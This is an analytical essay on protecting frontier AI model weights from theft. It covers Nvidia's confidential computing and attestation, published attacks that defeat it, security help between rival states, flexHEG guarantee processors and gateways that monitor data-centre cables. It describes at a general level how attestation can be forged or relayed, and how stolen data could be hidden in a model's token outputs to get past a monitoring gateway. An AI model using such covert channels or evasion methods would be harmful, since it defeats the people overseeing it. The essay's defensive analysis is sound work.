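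According to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the B200 chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed when the server starts. To provide confidential computing, the chip needs an Intel or AMD processor to create a confidential virtual machine, an isolated part of the server whose memory the processor encrypts. The developer's software runs inside this virtual machine.

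The next step is remote attestation, in which the chip produces a signed statement of what it is and which software it is running. The statement depends on a root key, a secret that Nvidia fuses into each chip at manufacture. Nvidia writes in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* that no software, firmware or host system ever has access to this key.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out the details on the H100, the previous generation. The chip combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, which signs the statement. The statement has 64 records with fingerprints of firmware and settings, so a change to the firmware would change the fingerprint. To check the statement, a verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier also checks with one Nvidia service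 whether any certificate has been revoked and gets the approved fingerprints from another.

The developer can leave much of this checking to others. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the evidence goes to Nvidia's or Intel's attestation service. Intel's service checks the evidence about Intel's processor and forwards the rest to Nvidia.

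If everything matches, the developer's server sends the decryption key to the confidential virtual machine. The software there decrypts the weights and passes them to the B200s over encrypted connections. The data centre's staff can still switch the machine off, but they shouldn't be able to read the model.

### Where the user depends on Nvidia

Nvidia controls most of what the developer relies on when deciding whether to release the key to the weights, though it doesn't hold the key itself. This gives the company, or a government that can compel it, a version of each of a supplier's three powers. The table lists what would be technically possible, but there is no public evidence that Nvidia has done any of it.

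| What the user relies on | Seeing | Changing | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root keys and certificates | A copied key could let a fake chip receive the weights | Nvidia could certify a fake chip as genuine | Nvidia could refuse to certify a genuine chip |
| Firmware signing | Signed firmware could copy the weights | Signed firmware could weaken the protection | Nvidia could refuse to sign a repair |
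| Attestation service | Nvidia learns which machines ask for checks, and when | Nvidia could approve a machine that should fail | Nvidia could stop answering |
| List of revoked chips | Nvidia learns which chips someone is checking | Nvidia could revoke a sound chip | Nvidia could leave a compromised chip off the list |
| Updates | New driver code could read the weights | An update could add a flaw | Nvidia could keep back a repair |

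A root key could be copied, and users also have to trust the people who guard the keys further up the chain. For its network switches, Nvidia keeps one of these signing keys at its headquarters, and each factory has others that certify the devices made there. Customers can't simply substitute their own root, because Nvidia doesn't support other organisations' attestation certificates for the security chips in its networking equipment (Nvidia, 2026).

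To steal a model with a false certificate, a thief would also need the encrypted files and either a way to connect the fake chip to a real server or a second false statement about an Intel or AMD processor. An intelligence service might manage this, but it is much harder than ordering a company to sign a false certificate.

Nvidia could get the weights more directly through firmware. If it signed a version that leaked them and added that version's fingerprint to its approved list, attestation would still succeed, because it checks only that the chip is running firmware Nvidia approved, not what the firmware does. A developer could refuse new versions until its engineers had examined them, but Gu and colleagues found that most of the relevant code is closed.

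Running the verifier in-house only slightly reduces dependence on Nvidia, because the verifier that Gu and colleagues studied still contacts the company for approved fingerprints and revocations. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system for renting computers from strangers. The system combines statements from the Intel and Nvidia chips into a single proof, which makes it harder to move a protected machine or reuse its old answers elsewhere, but Intel and Nvidia still have to check the proof.

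That system repeats the check about every 72 minutes, whereas Nvidia says attestation typically happens once, at startup. If Nvidia stopped answering a customer's requests, a model that had already started could keep running until its next restart. Under the stricter system, it could lose its trusted status within about 72 minutes. Frequent checks catch tampering sooner, but they also let the manufacturer cut off a customer more quickly.

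The revocation list creates a similar risk. Nvidia runs an online service, described in its *API Documentation*, that reports in real time whether a chip's identity certificate is still valid. The list is useful because a chip whose key has leaked shouldn't receive anyone's secrets. But Washington could order Nvidia to revoke every chip known to be in China, which would disable the protection on those chips. They would still calculate, but any server that enforced the list would not send them decryption keys.

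Users can't avoid the problem by refusing updates. On 30 September 2026 Nvidia disclosed 114 vulnerabilities in its graphics drivers and related software, according to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). The main driver accounted for 98 of them, including some in firmware, and Nvidia rated 63 of those 98 as high severity. Nothing suggests that anyone planted them, and many probably don't affect confidential computing. Still, a customer without access to the fixes would be running software with publicly known vulnerabilities.

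### What has changed since RAND's report

The H100 already offered an early version of this protection when RAND's report came out, but it was awkward for large models, which need several chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypted neither its connections to other H100s nor its own memory, and the Blackwell generation added both kinds of encryption. Blackwell chips can work together in protected groups of up to eight. Nvidia writes in *Confidential AI Solutions* that its newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack.

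The protection's effect on speed has also become small when the software is configured well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on the same B200 server with the protection on and off. The protection reduced the speed of running a model by about 1 to 3% with well-configured software, and by 30 to 40% with some common configurations. It reduced training speed on eight chips by 10 to 13%, because the chips constantly exchange encrypted data.

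Nvidia advertises that its chips keep 98% of their normal performance with the protection turned on. In its own tests of one large model on the newer B300, performance fell by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the length of the requests and how many the chips handled at once. That is still a small loss compared with the value of protecting a leading model. But the tests measured only speed, and Asad and Grunseid assumed that the protection worked.

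Leading developers are interested in confidential computing, and Anthropic has published a paper on running models this way. But they don't use only Nvidia's chips. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic also uses Amazon's chips and Google's TPUs, and the TPUs don't yet support confidential computing. Even perfect protection on one kind of chip gains a developer little if it also copies the weights to an unprotected chip, because a thief can steal them there.

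RAND's five-year estimate looks too cautious about when the hardware would arrive. RAND also judged that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that judgment has held up better, because researchers have since broken important parts of the new protection.

### Attacks on protected memory and attestation

In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented TEE.fail, an attack that defeats the memory encryption of recent Intel and AMD processors. According to CyberInsider, it requires physical access to the server and equipment costing less than $1,000. SC Media reported that the researchers could also obtain attestation keys and use them to bypass Nvidia's confidential computing. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid statement that an unprotected machine is protected, and the developer's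 server may then send that machine the key to the weights.

Intel (2025) replied that its products were never supposed to stop this type of physical attack. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Nvidia's white paper, updated two months earlier, had listed as one of its goals that devices attached to a server's memory connections "cannot leak data or code". A customer who read only Nvidia's paper would have expected protection that Intel doesn't claim to provide.

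The next year, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a related attack on Intel and AMD processors. The researchers used a small, cheap device to interfere with confidential virtual machines, and on Intel's processors they could also forge attestation. They coordinated the disclosure with both companies. The attacker needs control of the server's software as well as the device, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

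Until manufacturers repair the hardware, *TEE Anchor* (2026) recommends checking which organisation manages a machine, since outsiders can't easily get into a well-guarded data centre. This is sensible advice, but it means trusting the operator again, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

Some of the newest attacks don't require physical access to the server. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD processors that lets someone who controls the hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines, read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation statements. *SKYFALL*, published in November 2026, shows that privileged software can extract data from AMD's confidential virtual machines. AMD gave that flaw an official identifier. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) presents both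 mainly as a danger from dishonest cloud companies. They are also a danger to a developer that owns its servers, because a criminal gang that took control of the hypervisor could carry out the same attacks.

Attestation can fail even when nobody has broken a chip. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden showed that an attacker can divert a protected connection, so that a customer checks a genuine machine but sends data to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the check to the connection, and none prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The weakness affected real products, including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately.

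None of these attacks targets Nvidia's chip itself, but they still put the weights at risk, because the decrypted weights pass through the Intel or AMD processor before reaching Nvidia's chip. Gu and colleagues wrote that any compromise of the confidential virtual machine also undermines the Nvidia chip's protection.

Their tests of the H100 produced milder findings. Turning on the protection hid nearly all of the chip's control registers from the server's owner, but 1,042 of the roughly four million locations they read still returned values. No public document explains what all of them do. The chip encrypted the contents of commands but left details such as their status exposed. The researchers couldn't assess one important route for data because Nvidia's software for it is closed-source. They reported their findings to Nvidia.

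On this evidence, confidential computing makes theft considerably harder for a curious administrator or a hacker who has broken into part of a network. It offers much less protection against a data centre owner willing to tamper with the machines, and a state could be such an owner.

### Computing on a rival's chip and trusting it with secrets

When a Chinese laboratory runs its model on Nvidia's chips, they already process its decrypted weights using Nvidia's firmware. But the laboratory doesn't have to trust Nvidia to keep those weights secret, because it can put the chips in its own guarded building, cut them off from the internet and watch every connection. Even if the firmware contained a backdoor, an attacker would still have to get the weights out of the building.

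If the laboratory relies on the chip's keys instead of those defences, Nvidia's honesty becomes one of the few things protecting the weights, along with Intel's or AMD's. The laboratory might rent cheaper machines from a cloud company it doesn't know, because attestation is meant to show that the company can't read anything on them. Using two suppliers doesn't help much against the US government, since all three companies are American.

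Confidential computing can also weaken the laboratory's own defences. Nvidia disables debugging connections and performance counters in protected mode because a spy could use them to learn what the chip is doing. This is a good precaution, but the laboratory's engineers lose tools that might have helped them notice a chip behaving oddly. The usual attestation process also needs to contact Nvidia's servers, which a data centre with no internet connection cannot do.

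The laboratory's risk depends heavily on where the machines are. If they are in its own building in Beijing, the American government could order Nvidia and Intel to sign false statements, but would still have to obtain the encrypted files and reach the laboratory's key server. If they are in a data centre in Malaysia run by an American cloud company, it could also give orders to the operator, which has the files and the machines. Separating who runs the chip from who secures it, as Schneier describes, protects the customer poorly when one government can compel both.

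For an American developer, the reverse case would be a Huawei chip with similar features. The developer would have little reason to use one at home, where it can buy better American chips, and would more likely use one to serve customers in China from Chinese servers. Before sending the decryption key, it would receive a signed statement that the weights were safe. But Beijing can compel the company that holds the keys behind that statement, and can enter the building that houses the machine. I don't think a developer should release a leading model's key on that basis, however well designed the chip is.

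An ordinary criminal gang lacks the American and Chinese governments' power over their chipmakers, so it can't order Nvidia or Huawei to sign anything. A Chinese laboratory could therefore turn on Nvidia's protection in its own data centre as an extra barrier against thieves, while keeping its guards, its network controls and its own copy of the decryption key. If Nvidia were dishonest, the laboratory's other defences would still be in place. The laboratory would have to accept weaker monitoring of the chips and plan for when Nvidia's attestation service stopped responding.

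## How rival states could protect model weights without trusting each other's products

Security help can take forms other than a product. American specialists could help a Chinese laboratory guard its model weights by publishing a checklist, warning it about a gang's methods, or installing a monitoring system and sending people to run it. The laboratory could review the checklist line by line, but it would have to place a great deal of trust in the people running the system.

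### Six kinds of help, from least trust to most

A published standard requires the least trust. It might require two people to approve every copy of the weights, or limit the servers holding them to sending out a small amount of data per day. The laboratory writes its own software to meet these rules and buys its locks wherever it likes, so whoever wrote the standard gets no access to its machines. The laboratory can check everything except why the writers chose those rules. The five security levels in RAND's 2024 study already work this way, since Chinese engineers can read them as easily as American ones. Most of Crypto AG's customers, by contrast, had to take the company's word for how strong its ciphers were.

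General advice needs a little more trust because it is often private, so outsiders can't correct it. Suppose American officials warn the laboratory that a gang has been bribing data centre contractors. The laboratory can investigate its own contractors, and it loses only some time if the warning is false. But it can't tell what the officials left out, and advice only about contractors might distract it from a network flaw that the NSA is using. The US Commerce Department treated advice as fairly safe when it let Kaspersky keep selling threat reports and training to Americans.

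The United States and China have shared security advice before. Ten years ago they opened a joint centre for nuclear security outside Beijing, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks. Competition between them has since derailed the official work, though experts from both countries met there in July 2026. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for incidents, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

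Whoever provides security help also takes a risk, as Microsoft found when it suspected that someone had misused its early warnings. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that incident reporting and risk management are safer topics for Washington than technical help, which might also advance China's AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* goes further, proposing that the two countries exchange methods for testing models before release. Some tests are too sensitive to exchange. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that testing whether a model could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involves national security information that might leak to the other side.

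A laboratory that uses openly available code runs software written by others, but it can read every line and compile the program itself. Compiling it avoids the trouble British inspectors had matching Huawei's source code to the shipped program. The laboratory can also delay an update until its engineers have examined it. It still has to cut any connection to the supplier's servers, because open-source software can send data to its supplier. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, is open source but sends Nvidia the location of a customer's chips.

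Reading the code won't reliably reveal a planted bug that looks like an accident, but short programs and mathematical proof can help. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, while some open-source hypervisors have only tens of thousands, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). If a program is small enough, programmers can prove that the code does exactly what its specification says, as the developers of the seL4 operating system did in 2009. Such a proof would rule out planted bugs as well as accidental ones, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. It takes a lot of work, though, and covers only what the specification covers.

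Jointly designed hardware is harder to check. Both sides can examine the design, argue over each part and dismantle a random sample of the finished chips, but the laboratory can't cut open the chip it is going to use. Rivals can agree on a fairly simple device, as American and Russian scientists did when they specified the AVNG plutonium detector together, but that took them years.

The laboratory can judge a closed product, such as Kaspersky's antivirus program or Nvidia's firmware, only by its behaviour. It can record the data the product sends out but often can't decrypt it, and it can't know what the next update will do.

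Relying on a rival's resident staff or AI agents requires the most trust. If an American specialist works inside a Chinese laboratory's data centre, reading its logs and responding to intruders, the laboratory can escort him and record his commands, much as hosts accompany nuclear inspectors. But it can't erase what he learns about its defences. He might also be a spy, as was alleged but never proven of some Huawei maintenance technicians in Australia. An American AI agent doing the same job could act too fast for an escort to follow. Engineers also can't predict what it will do in a new situation by reading its weights as they would read code. If the agent runs on its supplier's servers, everything it reads goes there too.

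The order isn't strict. A technician who visits for one afternoon under escort may be less dangerous than a closed-source program that updates itself for ten years.

### When a rival's tool is worth the risk

Suppose a government is deciding whether its leading laboratory should use a security tool from a rival state. Without the tool, criminals have a 10% chance of stealing the weights each year, and the tool would cut that to 4%. The rival state might use the tool to steal the weights itself, which would do five times as much harm as a theft by criminals.

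These numbers are invented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025, so nobody can work out the real rates from past cases.

Let *C* be the cost of a theft by criminals and *p* the yearly chance of state theft that the tool adds. Then:

expected saving from fewer criminal thefts = (10% − 4%) × *C* = 6% × *C*

expected cost of extra state theft = *p* × 5*C*

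The tool is worth using only if 5*p* is less than 6%, so *p* has to be below 1.2%. Here *p* is only the chance of theft that the tool adds. If the rival's spies already had a 3% chance of stealing the weights by other means and the tool raised it to 3.5%, *p* would be 0.5%.

If a domestic company sells a tool that cuts criminal theft to 6%, the foreign tool improves on that by only two percentage points, and the limit on *p* falls to 2% divided by five, or 0.4%. The limit falls because the government has less to gain from the rival's tool, even though the tool is no more suspicious than before.

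A government can therefore refuse a product that it believes is probably honest. Suppose its intelligence officers see a one in 20 chance that the foreign tool has a backdoor and, if it does, a one in five chance each year that the rival will use it to steal the weights. Then *p* is 1%. The table compares the options, assuming that public advice alone would cut the chance of criminal theft to 8% and counting a theft by criminals as a loss of 100.

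| Option | Yearly chance of theft by criminals | Added yearly chance of theft by the rival state | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new protection | 10% | 0% | 10 |
| Public advice only | 8% | 0% | 8 |
| Foreign tool | 4% | 1% | 9 |
| Home-made tool | 6% | 0% | 6 |

The foreign tool is the best at stopping criminals, but even plain advice beats it once the government counts the risk from the rival.

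The United States and China both have large security industries, so for most software each can use a domestic product instead of a rival's. This makes the American ban on Kaspersky and China's instruction to replace American and Israeli security software easier to defend than they would be on the public evidence against the suppliers alone. The argument doesn't help a government whose domestic products are much worse than it admits.

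A government with no tool of its own and no useful advice should accept the foreign one, because doing so lowers its expected loss from 10 to 9. This makes Iran's decision to keep buying from Crypto AG look less foolish, although the chance that the Americans would read its messages turned out to be far higher than 1%. A government on good terms with the supplier's country could accept still more risk. If theft by that country would do no more harm than theft by criminals, the limit on *p* would be 6%.

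States without their own substitutes for a rival's technology can try to spread the risk across suppliers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says enforcement features in American chips could push buyers towards companies in countries such as France and Israel, which might seem politically neutral. But the Swiss company Crypto AG also seemed neutral while the CIA secretly co-owned it, and China has already told companies to stop using Israeli security software.

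*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a similar problem for countries that rely on foreign AI models. If the United States cut off their access to its closed models, they could switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download. But in July 2026 the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. If it also started telling its allies which ones they could use, their access to both closed and open-weight models would depend on the US government.

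The weak point of the calculation is *p*, the added chance, because no government could have learned by inspecting Kaspersky, Huawei or Nvidia whether it was 0.3% or 1.3%. A government that can't tell has good reason to refuse the rival's help if it has an alternative, or to ask for a kind that gives the rival less access.

### Putting a guard on the chip

China's substitutes for Nvidia's AI chips are weaker, and smugglers kept finding buyers there for the originals. Rivals might therefore gain more from sharing hardware than from sharing antivirus software. The most developed proposal for shared hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets it out for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

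Under this proposal, each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, and everything going in or out would pass through that processor. The processor would encrypt a model's weights before they left the enclosure, so that only other approved devices could decrypt them. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a circuit that wiped the secrets on both chips. The circuit could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

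This resembles confidential computing, but the design would be fully open source, whereas most of the relevant Nvidia code is closed.

The proposal also brings back the problem of remote shutdown. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might have to install a firmware update about every three months to avoid blocking the AI chip. Whoever signs the updates could then disable a rival's data centres by withholding a signature. The proposal would let states choose who sets the device's rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of governments. If the device is used to prevent theft, the owner could keep that power, since it already wants its weights to be safe.

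An open design doesn't settle who makes the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss this in the most detail, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They think states could start by reviewing an existing security chip, but that commercial designers face weaker attackers and rush to beat their competitors. A new joint design would take longer, but engineers from each side would have to justify every choice to the other, which would make a planted weakness much harder to hide.

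Two blocs that couldn't work together so closely might each supply a guarantee processor. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. If an American processor added stolen weights to an outgoing message, its output wouldn't match the Chinese processor's, and the theft would fail. Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two processors might raise the cost of the security parts from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. The device would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted, so each bloc might build one, with one inside the other.

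However, two processors would protect against theft better than against sabotage. Either bloc could lock the device by making its own processor return a wrong answer, so the United States and China would each gain a kill switch over the other's chips.

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips. This makes sense for an agreement that limits AI development, because the Americans would want China's chips in enclosures that China couldn't open to cheat. It works badly against theft, because China would want enclosures that the Americans couldn't open, and an American manufacturer would have a reason to leave itself a way in. Aarne and Petrie would therefore keep the manufacturer away from the finished chips, so that it would at least have to break into the building to use that way in.

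Aarne and Petrie would also have an international body watch the factories and test a random sample of about one device in 1,000. If someone had rigged 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 63%. But they point out that a thief may need only one rigged device to get a model out, and the chance of catching it is 0.1%. Their plan to assign devices to customers at random is more useful in that case, because an intelligence service that had rigged one device couldn't choose which laboratory received it.

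### Watching the cables

States could monitor the cables that leave the data centre instead of guarding each chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that does this without needing a processor trusted by both sides. The gateway makes hashes, or short fingerprints, of all the data going in and out, and sends only the hashes to the other state's inspectors. The inspectors can later ask the owner to produce the data behind a particular hash, and a separate secure facility checks that data without showing it to the inspectors.

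The owner fears that the gateway will send the inspectors more than hashes. The design therefore uses a passive optical splitter, a piece of glass that sends a copy of the light down a second fibre. The owner reads the copy to confirm that it contains the right hashes and nothing else. The splitter has no processor or software that anyone could rig.

Network traffic also needs some random numbers, and whoever picked them could hide messages in them. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them, so neither side can control the result. The gateway also releases data on a fixed schedule so nobody can send a message by varying the timing.

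The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. Running the same model twice on the same input can give slightly different results, and someone who controlled those differences could use them to hide about 0.1 bits of stolen data in each token, or piece of a word. A centre with 200,000 chips might produce 400 million tokens a second. In this worst case, it would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Cankaya and colleagues think developers can prevent most of this leakage by making models give exactly the same output every time, so that any change can be detected.

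The gateway is designed to catch an owner who secretly runs work for itself. A laboratory worried only about theft wouldn't need to send hashes to anyone. But it could still use a splitter to check a rival's security device, by making a single fibre the device's only link to the outside world and comparing everything the device sends with what it should be sending. This would work only if the laboratory could predict the correct output, as it can with a hash but not with an antivirus program's encrypted reports.

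### Chips that are already installed

A new enclosure or gateway doesn't remove a backdoor from a chip already in use. Baker and colleagues describe how a state could check chips it didn't design. Its engineers would take a random sample, strip each chip layer by layer, photograph the layers with an electron microscope and compare the circuits with the published design. To save time, they could scan only the part that handles security.

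They would also have to check the published design itself for backdoors and find a way to remove the designer's usual power to sign new firmware. If the chips failed, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for checking that a chip is clean and finds that none is enough alone. It recommends combining several and concentrating on the chips whose compromise would do the most damage. It also calls for neutral bodies to do the checking. Those bodies would need protection from the intelligence services that bought Crypto AG.

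### Limits on AI development and protection from theft

Most of this research is about how countries could catch each other breaking agreed limits on AI development, such as a cap on how much computing power a country can use to train a model. Some of the proposed solutions don't apply to theft, because a country trying to prevent it is protecting its own secrets.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 possible mechanisms and found that the ones treaties need most are the least developed. Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as with international nuclear inspections. This standard is reasonable for a limit on training, because a large training run can take months, which may give the other side time to respond. It is a poor standard for theft, because the thief may have copied the weights before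 anyone notices the tampering, and nobody can take them back.

| Proposal | Main purpose | Readiness, according to its proponents |
|---|---|---|
| FlexHEGs (Petrie and colleagues) | Both limits and theft | Some version is feasible, but strong physical security and checking methods could take several years |
| Gateway on the cables (Cankaya and colleagues) | Finding undeclared work | A small team could build a demonstration in a few months, but the full design needs testing |
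| Six separate ways of checking compliance, from chip features to whistleblowers (Baker and colleagues) | Limits | Interviews and whistleblower schemes need little preparation, but states could probably evade the technical methods until research advances |
| Meters on chips that count calculations (Ansari) | Limits | 18 months to four years of development, then four more years to spread widely |

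Some of the technical work has been tried on real machines, in two projects about the pace of AI development. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The system records network traffic and repeats some calculations to check a developer's claims. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures.

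*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, also deals with checking commitments and says that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) assesses whether verification mechanisms would work technically but leaves out sovereignty objections, which have decided most cases involving security products.

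Protecting weights from theft can also help verify international agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that inspectors could monitor how a country uses a model only if its weights stayed in a few known places. The country would therefore need very strong security that the other side could verify. Security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to achieve. To prevent theft, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes hardware that always keeps custody of the weights, and adds that the same hardware could support international agreements.

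### Three objections

Even a published standard could contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention two American encryption standards that people have suspected the NSA of weakening. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of producing random numbers from fixed values. Whoever chose those values could have done so in a way that let them predict the numbers. Researchers pointed this out in 2007, but the method remained an official standard for years. The other was DES. Its key was too short, but the NSA's suspicious changes to its internal tables turned out to strengthen it against an attack that wasn't yet publicly known.

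Publication therefore helps outsiders find a weakness but doesn't make anyone act on it. Keeping such choices out of the shared standard is a better protection. The standard could require laboratories to encrypt their weights at all times but let each country use its own cipher. It could also require two people to approve every copy, a rule with no unexplained numbers that could hide a weakness.

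Another objection is that defences developed separately may be weaker. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes progress on its own track without a binding agreement. A Chinese team working from a public document might miss things American engineers had learned from years of break-ins. In *Keep your enemies safer*, Ding finds that countries have a mixed record of helping others secure nuclear weapons, and argues that features of the technology affect whether such help is feasible. Some defences may be too complicated to pass on in writing.

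But a weaker defence can still be the better choice, as the home-made tool was in the worked example. Separate systems also mean that a gang that breaks into an American laboratory can't automatically use the same flaw in China. Specialists can also share tests without sharing tools. Americans could publish a set of known attacks, and the Chinese laboratory could try them on its own defences and keep the results to itself. The Americans would have to leave out attacks that nobody can stop yet, because gangs would read the list too.

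The hardest objection to answer is that a government could use the fear of backdoors as an excuse to accept no obligations. Trust is already low. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that Chinese state media have accused the United States of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Beijing could reject every American device as a spying tool and then say it had no way to meet the standard.

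An agreement could make that excuse less useful by specifying how secure the models must be rather than which products must protect them. If China promised that a criminal gang couldn't copy its leading models, it could keep the promise with Chinese chips, software and guards. The United States would struggle to verify this, because an inspection thorough enough to prove that the defences worked would also show American spies how to get past them. Weak verification does less harm to an agreement against theft than to one that limits AI development, because a country that neglects its own security mostly makes its own models easier to steal, while one that secretly breaks a limit may gain an advantage over its rival.
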